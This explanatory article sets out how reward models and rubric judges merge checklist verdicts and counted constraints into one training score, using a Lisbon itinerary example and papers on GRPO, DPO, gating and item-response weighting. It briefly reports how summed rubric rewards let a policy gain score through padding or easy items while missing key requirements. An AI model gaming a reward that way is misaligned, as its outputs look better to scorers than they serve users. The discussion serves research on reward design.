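# How reward models combine checklist items and counted constraints into a single score

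## Reward models, checklists and the need for one number

Developers turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant in several stages. The later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the scorer is called the reward model. More generally, a reward model is any model that scores responses in order to train another model or select among its outputs. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of these methods, begins with a broad definition that includes trained networks, general language models prompted to grade, and hand-written rules.

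A user's request often contains several requirements. *Autorubric* (2026) takes 402 prompts from an instruction-following benchmark, with an average of 7.44 expert-written yes/no criteria per prompt. All of a prompt's criteria have to be combined into one score.

Suppose a user writes, "Plan a weekend in Lisbon for two with exactly five activities, at most 300 euros in total, at least one free activity, a friendly tone, and practical details for each." Response A is charming and detailed, but it lists six activities costing 340 euros. Response B meets every requirement except the friendly tone.

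| Requirement | Response A | Response B | Settled by counting or adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five activities | broken | met | yes |
| At most 300 euros in total | broken | met | yes |
| At least one free activity | met | met | yes |
| Friendly tone | met | broken | no |
| Practical details for each activity | met | met | no |

Each row is a constraint, a requirement in the request that a response can meet or break. The first three constraints are countable. Tone is a matter of judgement, and whether the details are practical is mostly a matter of judgement too.

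### Why the policy needs a single number

The usual training objective already has the single number in it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is the prompt, y a response that the policy π writes, and r(x, y) its reward. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage; KL measures how far apart the two models' output distributions lie, and β sets how much the drift costs. The first term is an average of rewards, and the algorithm tries to make it as large as possible.

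That only makes sense if rewards can be averaged and if, for any two responses, one reward is higher or the two are equal. The Lisbon verdicts do not meet these conditions. A is better on tone, B is better on the count and the budget, and nothing about the two plans determines how much friendliness is worth one surplus activity. Someone has to set that trade-off, or a network has to learn it. Wu notes that single numbers are the most common reward format because they are simple and work directly with reinforcement learning algorithms.

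Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes in the setting of mathematical reasoning, illustrates how a training algorithm uses the single score. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and a reward model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A response with a reward of 0.6 therefore becomes more probable if its group averages 0.4 and less probable if its group averages 0.8. If all the responses in a group score the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, while rubric-based training runs have used 16 or 8.

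In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. If Response A scored above its group's average, the algorithm would reinforce the sixth activity, which broke a constraint, along with the charming opening line, which raised the score. The policy therefore can't learn anything from that response that the score leaves out.

### Scores learned from comparisons

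Most classic reward models are trained on human comparisons. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then fit a network, called a preference-trained reward model, to many such pairs. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard architecture as a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the internal representation at the last token into one number for the whole response.

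The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that A is preferred to B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so that the probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

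The label on a pair is a single bit that records which response the labeller preferred, but not why. If a labeller prefers Response A, the network has to learn from thousands of other pairs whether warmth outweighed the budget or the labeller never added up the prices. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as Rafailov and colleagues show, adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. A score is therefore informative only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, and no particular value indicates that a response broke the budget.

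Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the same pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It replaces the learned score with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model did, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to it. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

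DPO and GRPO also differ in where their responses come from. *DeepSeekMath* classifies DPO as offline, because its pairs come from the initial model, and GRPO as online, because the current policy generates new responses throughout training. Comparing a DPO experiment with a GRPO experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data.

DPO requires only a winner between two responses, but when a checklist decides the winner, its verdicts still have to be combined first. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists one such method, RLCF, which combines checklist scores in a weighted sum and then trains by DPO.

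### Judges, checklists and program checks

An LLM judge is a general language model that developers prompt to grade a response. It needs no preference data of its own, and it can follow instructions about what to grade, which a preference-trained network with a single output cannot readily do. In the simplest setup, developers give the judge the request and the response and ask for a rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes this setup as a baseline, with ratings from 1 to 10 rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and used as the reward.

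The alternative is to first write down what a good response must do. A criterion is one item on a grading list, usually answered yes or no. A checklist is a list of yes/no criteria for a particular request, like the first column of the Lisbon table. A rubric is a checklist whose criteria carry weights, sometimes negative ones for faults. Usage in the literature is looser. Shan and Shao call any structured set of criteria a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics (one overall judgement), analytic rubrics (a score for each dimension, such as clarity) and atomic rubrics (minimal yes/no propositions), and treats the holistic kind as a precursor of the other two. Checklists as defined here are atomic rubrics.

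Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics in training for some 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a language model with access to a reference answer wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Pitfalls name common errors, but the researchers phrase them positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns points for avoiding the error. Other rubrics instead give negative weights to items that name errors.

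A program check is code that tests a constraint exactly, for example by counting list items or adding up prices. Training on rewards from such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is standard in mathematics and programming, where code can compare a final answer with the known one or run a test. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a reward is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion of weight 1 and a program in place of the judge. *Autorubric* notes that a judge's verdicts on criteria are interpretable, but no program guarantees them. Chen and colleagues describe systems that combine the two methods, sending each criterion in a list to either a program or an LLM judge depending on its nature. For the Lisbon request, a program would check the first three rows and a judge would assess the last two.

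A judge can score a response in two ways. In overall scoring, it gives one verdict or number for the whole response, even if it has a checklist of criteria. In item-by-item scoring, it gives a separate verdict for each criterion. The aggregation is the rule, written or learned, that combines these separate verdicts.

### Three places where requirements merge

Scalar reward models and rubric-based training both merge several judgements of quality into one number, but at different points. Critics of single-number rewards often describe this merging as a collapse. Chen and colleagues argue that scalar rewards fold many dimensions of quality into one undifferentiated score, whereas rubric rewards preserve feedback on each dimension. But Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that a rubric's verdicts also have to become one number before reinforcement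 learning can use them, and that the common method, adding up points, gives the same reward to quite different patterns of verdicts. Whether a reward model collapses the constraints is therefore a separate question at each point where merging can happen.

A trained network can combine the criteria internally. A preference-trained reward model takes in the Lisbon request and a plan and outputs one number, without producing a readable verdict on the budget. How it weighs charm against arithmetic depends on its parameters, which were trained to fit the labellers' choices. A researcher can test this learned behaviour by taking a response, breaking one constraint while changing as little else as possible, and seeing whether the score drops and by how much.

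The merge can also happen inside a judge that gives one overall verdict. Gunjal and colleagues use the term implicit aggregation for the version in which the judge receives the full list of criteria, with labels such as Essential and Important, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. They count it as an advantage that nobody has to tune weights by hand. However, a rating of 7 for Response A is ambiguous, because the judge may have missed the sixth activity or may have noticed it and given it little weight. The question of collapse is again empirical, but the rating alone can't separate what the judge detected from how it weighed what it detected.

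In the third case the merge is a formula on paper. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. A judge answers each criterion separately, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with c_j equal to 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j the criterion's weight. They set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential items, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfalls. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

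When a written formula combines the verdicts, anyone can work out before training starts how a violation that the scorer catches will affect the score. Experiments are still needed to check whether the judge or program gets each verdict right, including whether it misses violations by marking broken constraints as met. A weighted sum allows compensation, in which points from satisfied criteria make up for a broken one. Other formulas allow less compensation. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, and a gate sets the reward to zero, or caps it, when an essential criterion fails.

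A merge can be partly written and partly learned. Yazdani and colleagues keep a separate verdict for each criterion but replace the fixed weights with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. A network uses each criterion's text to predict how difficult the criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the level of overall quality that best explains a response's whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior assumption about how quality is distributed. Two responses with equal point totals can therefore receive different rewards. The method assumes that every criterion in a rubric indicates one shared underlying quality. That seems reasonable for a set of medical facts, but less plausible for a friendly tone and a 300-euro limit, because a writer can easily satisfy one without the other.

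GRPO's normalisation can lose further information after the formula has combined the rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two responses and two yes/no rewards that the developer adds together. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are about −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response now satisfies both requirements instead of one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that when developers add rewards before normalising within the group, many different combinations of rewards map to the same advantage. Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. They then rescale across the whole batch to keep the numbers in a stable range. This method retains more of the difference between responses,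 but the update still uses only one number for each response.

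## The arithmetic of combining criteria

Once a judge or a program has given a yes/no verdict on every criterion, the aggregation rule determines how much each violation lowers the score. As before, c_j is the verdict on criterion j and w_j is its weight. Under the weighted average, R_avg below, a broken constraint lowers the score by its share of the total weight, and the response can make up the loss on other criteria. For rubrics with negative weights, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric-based training for medical advice and other open-ended tasks, gives the usual formula. It subtracts the penalties from the points earned, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Meeting other criteria can still offset a penalty, and once the score reaches zero, further faults don't lower it.

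An all-or-nothing reward multiplies the verdicts:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_j c_j$$

One broken constraint brings the reward to 0, and four more make no difference.

If the judge reports a probability p_j that the response meets criterion j, the developer can multiply the probabilities:

$$R_{\text{prod}} = \prod_j p_j$$

A suspected violation then reduces the whole reward by a large factor, though not necessarily to zero. The product equals the probability that the response meets every criterion only if the judgements are independent for that response.

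A gate can be combined with an average. Let E be the set of criteria that the developer has declared essential:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \Big(\prod_{j \in E} c_j\Big) \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

Breaking an essential criterion gives zero, while breaking any other costs only its share of the weight.

The table shows the results of these rules for the two Lisbon plans. Response A is charming but violates the activity count and the budget, while Response B fails only the friendly tone criterion. For the product, the judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to each criterion it marks as met and 0.1 to each it marks as violated. The last column covers the case where the judge misses each of A's two violations half the time.

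| Rule | A | B | A on average, with missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average, tone and detail doubled | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.007 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| Gate on count and budget, times average | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

If the verdicts are correct, B scores higher with equal weights. Doubling the weights on tone and practical detail produces a tie, and tripling them puts A ahead. Both plans meet the criteria for detail and a free activity, so A scores higher only if the weight on tone exceeds the combined weight on count and budget. A developer could easily set such weights without noticing that they let a friendly tone make up for a 40-euro overspend.

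The all-or-nothing rule scores the two plans as equally bad. The gate separates them clearly, but only because someone put the count and the budget in E.

### Missed violations

For the last column, suppose that the judge misses each of A's two violations independently and grades everything else correctly. Under the equal-weight average, each missed violation adds the full weight of its criterion back to the score, so A scores 0.60 a quarter of the time, 0.80 half the time and 1.00 a quarter of the time. Its mean is 0.80, the same as B's, so on average the reward does not train the policy to prefer the plan that respects the budget.

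The gate opens only when the judge misses both violations, which happens a quarter of the time. A then scores 1.00, so its expected reward is 0.25. The all-or-nothing rule also gives A an expected reward of 0.25, but it gives B 0 because the judge always notices the unfriendly tone. Being strict about every criterion can therefore favour a response whose faults the judge sometimes misses over one with a smaller fault that it always notices.

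The expected gated reward depends heavily on whether the judge's misses are independent. If the judge either catches both violations or misses both, the average for A is still 0.80, but the gate opens half the time and the expected gated reward doubles to 0.50, the same as if A had broken only the budget. An average depends only on how often the judge misses each violation, while a product of verdicts also depends on how often it misses them together.

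### A sum that behaves like "and"

Adding scores normally lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but a suitable transformation of the scores before they are added limits this. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Their goal is for the trained policy to write responses as the original model would if it kept only those that are "good" on every property.

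The best solution to the standard objective, expected reward minus a penalty for drift, multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(u/β), where u is the reward and β is the weight on the drift penalty. Weighting each response by its chance of being good, raised to the power 1/β, therefore requires u to be the logarithm of that chance.

A preference-trained reward model doesn't supply this chance directly, because only differences between its scores have a meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry model then supplies the probability of that from the difference between the two scores. With several properties, each with its own reward model r_i, the combined reward is

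$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where r_i^ref is the reference response's score on property i. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so u is the log of the product of probabilities. If a judge gives a probability for each checklist item directly, the same reasoning leads to the sum of log p_j.

Every term in this sum is at most zero, so the total can't exceed its lowest term. If a plan has a 1% chance of meeting the budget, its reward is at most log 0.01, about −4.6, however well it meets the other criteria. The slope of each term also matters for training, because a small increase in a raw score raises its term by 1 − σ times that increase. Raising the score of a property that already has a 99% chance of being good therefore adds about 1% of what it would add under a plain sum, while the same increase for a property with a 10% chance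 adds 90%.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses, one with a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties and one with chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to exactly the same total, because the second response's very high score on one property makes up for its poor score on the other. Under the transformed sum, with β = 1, training favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8, the ratio of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) to 0.45 (0.45 × 0.99). A high score can still partly make up for a low one, since chances of 90% and 50% score about the same as 67% and 67%.

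The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right for every property and that judgements are independent, so whether a given response to a given prompt counts as good on one property does not depend on the verdict on another. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it is more doubtful for "at most 300 euros" and "gives the price of each activity", since one misread price could affect both verdicts.

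Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model (a Google language model) to be both helpful and harmless, using a separate reward model for each property. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weightings for the latter. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of up to 191 samples. It also produced responses whose two scores were closer together. In a test on helpfulness alone, fixing the reference score at zero for every prompt did worse than leaving the scores untransformed. The study involved two broad qualities and no countable constraints, so it is stronger evidence for the mathematics than for any particular way of grading a checklist.

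### The cost of strictness

A strict rule, which scores a response 0 unless it meets every item, often gives no training signal on long checklists. Suppose a response meets each of ten items with probability 0.7, independently. It meets all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The chance that a group of eight responses contains at least one full pass is 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁸, or about 20%. In the other 80% of groups, every response scores 0, and GRPO, which learns from differences within the group, learns nothing from the prompt. Larger groups help but take more computation. A group of 16 contains a full pass 37% of the time, and a group of 64 does 84% of the time. Averaging the items gives almost every group some signal, because the number of items met typically varies by one or two between responses.

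Assuming independence makes these figures too pessimistic if some responses are better than others on every item. Suppose that half the responses meet each item with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but about 17% of responses now meet every item, and nearly four in five groups contain at least one such response.

When passes are rare, the reward is also sensitive to the judge's errors. In the original example, a judge that misses one violation in ten, but never rejects an item that the response meets, would pass 4.3% of responses instead of 2.8%. About a third of the responses with a reward of 1 would violate at least one item.

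Some rules fall between the two extremes. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with checklist verdicts, uses one in the version of its method where the policy grades its own responses. A response that meets every item earns 1, and any other response earns the share of items it meets multiplied by a scaling factor. With a factor of 0.5 and five items, going from three items to four adds 0.10, and meeting the fifth adds 0.60. Partial progress still raises the score, but an incomplete response always scores below 0.5.

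*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes another compromise, called ProRubric. It divides the checklist into two to five groups, each covering a phase of the task. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, and the reward is a weighted average over the groups. If the ten items in the example form two groups of five, the share of GRPO groups with at least one non-zero reward rises from 20% to about 95%. Passing one group of criteria can still make up for failing the other, but meeting four criteria in a group doesn't make up for missing the fifth.

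### The incentive to meet each criterion

The choice of rule also affects which criteria are worth improving. Let p_i now be the probability that the policy's response meets criterion i. Under a weighted average, the expected reward is the weighted average of these probabilities, so

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{avg}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This derivative is the gain in expected reward per unit of added probability of meeting the criterion. Under an average, the gain is fixed, regardless of how difficult the criterion is or whether the response meets the others. This result doesn't require the criteria to be independent.

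For a group of criteria that must hold together, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does assume independence. The chance that group k succeeds is then the product of its members' probabilities, and differentiating removes one factor:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Here W_k is the total weight of the group that contains criterion i. Meeting the criterion raises the expected score by the group's share of the weight multiplied by the probability that the rest of the group holds. This increase is close to the group's whole weight when the criterion is the last one missing from a nearly complete group, and close to zero when the other criteria usually fail.

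Suppose a policy meets the Lisbon budget 20% of the time and every other requirement 90% of the time. With equal weights, the values are as follows.

| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Average | All-or-nothing | Gate times average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Activity count | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Each of the other three | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Both strict rules concentrate the incentive on keeping to the budget, where the policy is weakest. The incentive is stronger under the gate, because a plan that passes also earns the points from the average. Under the gate, better tone adds almost nothing to the reward until the policy learns to keep to the budget.

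The reward for each unit of probability doesn't reflect how hard that probability is to gain. In the medical setting of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about urgency may add as much to the score as a reminder to drink water, although the reminder is far easier to learn. A policy that maximises the sum will therefore tend to satisfy the easy items first. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what a training algorithm will do.

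The paper also reports a direct test that required no training, in which the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each reward changed. A harmless paraphrase added about one point under every rule. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 0.3 when the same criteria had to hold in groups. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 under grouping. Grouping therefore removed the reward for padding but left the penalty for the omission small. The formula suggests that this is because a deletion cannot lower the score of a group that was already failing.

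ProRubric gives each group a failure clause that names a condition voiding the group, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses, deleting the key advice lowered the score by 2.2 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test lowered it by 5.8, compared with a gain of 0.3 under the sum. In this full version, the judge reads a description of the whole group and returns one verdict on it. No code multiplies separate verdicts, so the "and" depends on the judge applying the description as written.

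### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

The formulas so far treat weights as the measure of a criterion's influence, which holds only if the judge separates met from broken equally well on every criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score when responses meet it minus the average score when they break it:

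$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{broken}]$$

D_k is the judge's score on criterion k. With yes/no verdicts, the gain Δ_k is the rate at which the judge accepts responses that meet the criterion minus the rate at which it accepts responses that violate it. A criterion with weight w_k then has an effective weight of w_k Δ_k.

For two responses i and j, where i truly meets more criteria, Fan and colleagues split the difference between their equal-weight rewards into three parts:

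$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

The base signal B is the average gain multiplied by the difference in the number of criteria met, divided by the number of criteria K. The imbalance term G compares the gains of the criteria that only i meets with those that only j meets:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})$$

where Y is 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and Δ̄ is the average gain. The residual E collects the judge's remaining deviations from its usual scores. The split is an algebraic identity and assumes nothing about independence. To conclude that B favours the better response, one needs only a positive average gain.

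The Lisbon example with missed violations fits this account. The judge misses half the violations of the count and budget criteria, so those two have gains of 0.5. The other three have gains of 1, which makes the average gain 0.8. B meets one more criterion than A, which gives a base signal of 0.8/5 = 0.16 in B's favour. But B does better on the two low-gain criteria and A does better on a high-gain one, so the imbalance term is −0.16. The two terms cancel, and both plans have an expected score of 0.80.

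Fan and colleagues measured these effects with two open-weight judges, Mistral-7B and the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. As a continuous score, they used the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". One dataset, PointRubric, comes with a label for each criterion. For the other, RubricHub-6, they generated new responses and took the labels from a review by models, without human annotation. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the rewards order correctly when the imbalance term is positive and when it is negative, and the percentage of prompts on which they reproduce the complete true order.

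| Judge and dataset | Pairs right, imbalance helps | Pairs right, imbalance hurts | Full order right, raw scores | Full order right, gains equalised | Full order right, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00 | 86.44 | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24 | 75.71 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08 | 94.25 | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
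| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26 | 89.90 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling each criterion so that responses that break it average 0 and responses that meet it average 1. They used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have, and accuracy still fell in all four settings. It fell because rescaling divides by the gain. Where the gain is small, this magnifies the judge's random errors along with its signal, so the problem moves from G to E. The same correction hardly changed accuracy when they used yes/no verdicts.

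The alternative, dual-center clipping, limits extreme scores but leaves the gains unequal. For each prompt, it pools the judge's scores for all responses and criteria, divides them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It raises any score below the lower median to that median, reduces any score above the upper median to that median, and averages the results to get the reward. A single criterion can therefore change the difference between two responses' rewards by at most the distance between the medians divided by K, the number of criteria.

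Clipping beat the raw scores in every setting, though by as little as half a point for Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric. Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit. Applying only that limit ranked 1,004 of 1,964 prompt groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for the full method. When Mistral-7B was trained with GRPO, with three runs per method, clipped rewards raised its score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while raw rewards raised it to 45.8. That benchmark uses a critic model to grade general writing criteria, so the gain is not evidence of better adherence to counts or budgets.

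Fan and colleagues also tried weighting "hard" criteria three times as heavily as "soft" ones, following the benchmark's importance weights. Compared with equal weights, this lowered the share of fully correct orders in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. One explanation is that a large weight on a criterion the judge can barely assess mostly amplifies noise.

In the main comparison, though, the "true" order ranks responses by the number of criteria they meet. A response that breaks the budget but meets two more soft criteria ranks above one that keeps to the budget. The figures therefore measure how closely a reward reproduces an equal-weight average, but they don't show whether an average is the right target.

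### When splitting a verdict reduces noise

Dash and colleagues define a response's true value as 1 if it meets every item and 0 otherwise. They compare two imperfect estimates of this value: a single yes/no verdict on the whole response and the average of K yes/no verdicts on separate items.

Averaging verdicts across checklist items reduces noise. A single yes/no verdict can have a variance as high as 1/4. If the judge's errors on different items are independent for a given response, the average of K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five items. The reduction is smaller when errors tend to occur together.

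But averaging also introduces a bias, because an incomplete response earns partial credit when its true value is 0. The two Lisbon plans would earn 0.60 and 0.80 even from a perfect judge. Longer checklists don't remove this bias.

Dash and colleagues combine both effects by asking which method brings the training update closer, in mean squared error, to the update that true full success would produce. For a response that meets every item, splitting helps whenever the judge accepts met items at least as often as it accepts fully correct responses. For a failing response, let f be the rate at which the overall verdict wrongly passes it, f′ the rate of missed violations on single items, h′ the rate at which the judge accepts met items, and m the share of items that the response meets. Splitting is then guaranteed to help if

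$$\big(f' + (h' - f')\,m\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \;\le\; f$$

The term in brackets is the response's expected average item score. The more items a failing response meets, the higher this score and the harder it is to satisfy the condition.

At the rates Dash and colleagues measured for one 20-billion-parameter judge (f = 0.338, f′ = 0.283, h′ = 0.873), a five-item checklist satisfies the condition only if the failing response meets no more than about 43% of the items. With unlimited items, the limit rises to only about 51%. Both Lisbon plans meet a much larger share, and for near misses like these, splitting estimates full success less accurately than one noisy overall verdict. But splitting has a large advantage on responses that deserve full reward, because the same judge accepted 87.3% of met items, compared with only 47.7% of fully correct responses when giving an overall verdict.

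Dash and colleagues report that 81.5% of sampled responses satisfied a related condition on bias alone. But with this judge's rates, a failing response can satisfy that condition only if it meets less than a tenth of its items. The 81.5% must therefore consist almost entirely of responses that met all of their items or none, so the figure is probably a poor guide to long checklists with many near misses.

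The analysis makes strong simplifications besides independence. It gives the judge the same error rates on every item, although the gains that Fan and colleagues measured varied widely. It also assumes that an overall verdict wrongly passes a plan with one fault as often as a plan with five. The error measure counts a constant added to every reward as a mistake, although GRPO would subtract it. Whether partial credit is a bias also depends on the target, and a developer who thinks that Response B deserves most of the points would not consider it one.

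### Weighting verdicts by how informative they are

The item-response method of Yazdani and colleagues rewards a response with the quality level that best explains its verdicts. In their model, a response of quality z meets criterion j with probability

$$P(c_j = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a_j determines how steeply that chance rises near b_j.

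A criterion is most informative about responses whose quality is near its difficulty. Yazdani and colleagues prove that if two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points is the most informative at every level of quality. If a logistic curve replaces Φ, difficulty doesn't affect the ranking, and responses are ranked by a weighted sum with the discriminations as weights.

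With the model's parameters held fixed, violating a criterion always lowers the reward, by an amount that depends on the other verdicts. No criterion overrides the rest, so a response that exceeds a budget can still make up for it by meeting other criteria. The estimated parameters describe how strongly a verdict indicates general quality, which is different from how much the user cares about that criterion.

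The proof of the information result assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. When Yazdani and colleagues checked this, the fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. The remaining dependence was concentrated among criteria with similar wording, which suggests that a checklist that repeats a requirement would still give it too much weight. They also found that 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. Such criteria don't affect comparisons under a weighted sum, but they can still affect the distances between rewards under the item-response model.

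The gains in training were modest. Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria across four datasets when trained with the method than with the ordinary weighted average. For two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had a single training run, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

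## Benchmarks that test whether scorers notice broken constraints

The aggregation rules above all combine separate verdicts on each criterion. A preference-trained reward model doesn't produce these verdicts, so whether it penalises a sixth activity depends on what it learned from its training pairs.

### How a count enters a learned score

Take a simplified network whose score has only two parts:

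$$r(x,y) = u\,T + v\,K$$

T is 1 if the tone is friendly and 0 if not. K is 1 if the response lists the requested number of items and 0 if not. Training sets the weights u and v. If both plans in a pair list five activities, or both list six, K cancels out of the score difference, so the pair has no effect on v.

Pairs that do differ on the count help only to the extent that labellers' choices depend on it. Suppose two plans are identical except that one has the required five activities and the other has six, and one labeller in five counts the activities while the rest choose at random. The plan with five activities then wins 60% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting v is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If labellers pick the friendlier of two otherwise equal plans 80% of the time, u is ln 4, or about 1.39. A network that fits these labels correctly will therefore score a friendly plan with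 six activities about one point above a cold plan with five.

The network must also be able to compute K. A standard preference-trained model produces its score without writing out a tally or adding up prices along the way. If it can't compute the count, it may rely on something that correlated with correct counts in the training data, such as length. If it does compute the count, it doesn't output it separately, so a small drop in score is as ambiguous as a judge's overall rating. Fitting a simple classifier to the network's internal activations could help distinguish a failure to count from a low weight on the count, but a benchmark uses only the scores.

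Some reward models have several outputs. ArmoRM (2024) predicts ratings for a fixed list of qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. A second, smaller network reads the prompt and sets the weights, and the final score is the weighted sum of the ratings. Developers can inspect the ratings, so the trade-off is easier to see than in a single-output model. However, the list is fixed before the user writes the request, so no output corresponds to a specific limit such as "at most 300 euros". Exceeding that limit can lower the score only through a broader rating, and higher ratings for other qualities can still offset the loss.

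### Ranking responses that differ on a constraint

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 scorers on 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. The instructions contain 5.38 constraints on average. They include 393 single requests, 202 conversations in which earlier constraints still apply, and 247 cases with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes priority over the user's. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses.

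Every response has a label for each constraint. Where an instruction came with a checking program, the researchers used it to label the responses. Otherwise, two trained student annotators judged each response independently, and an inspector made spot checks and settled disagreements. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was moderate to good at first, at 0.67, and reached 0.87 in a later round of cross-checking.

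To turn these labels into preferences, Wen and colleagues prefer response y to response y′ only if

$$c_k(y) \ge c_k(y') \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad c_k(y) > c_k(y') \text{ for some } k$$

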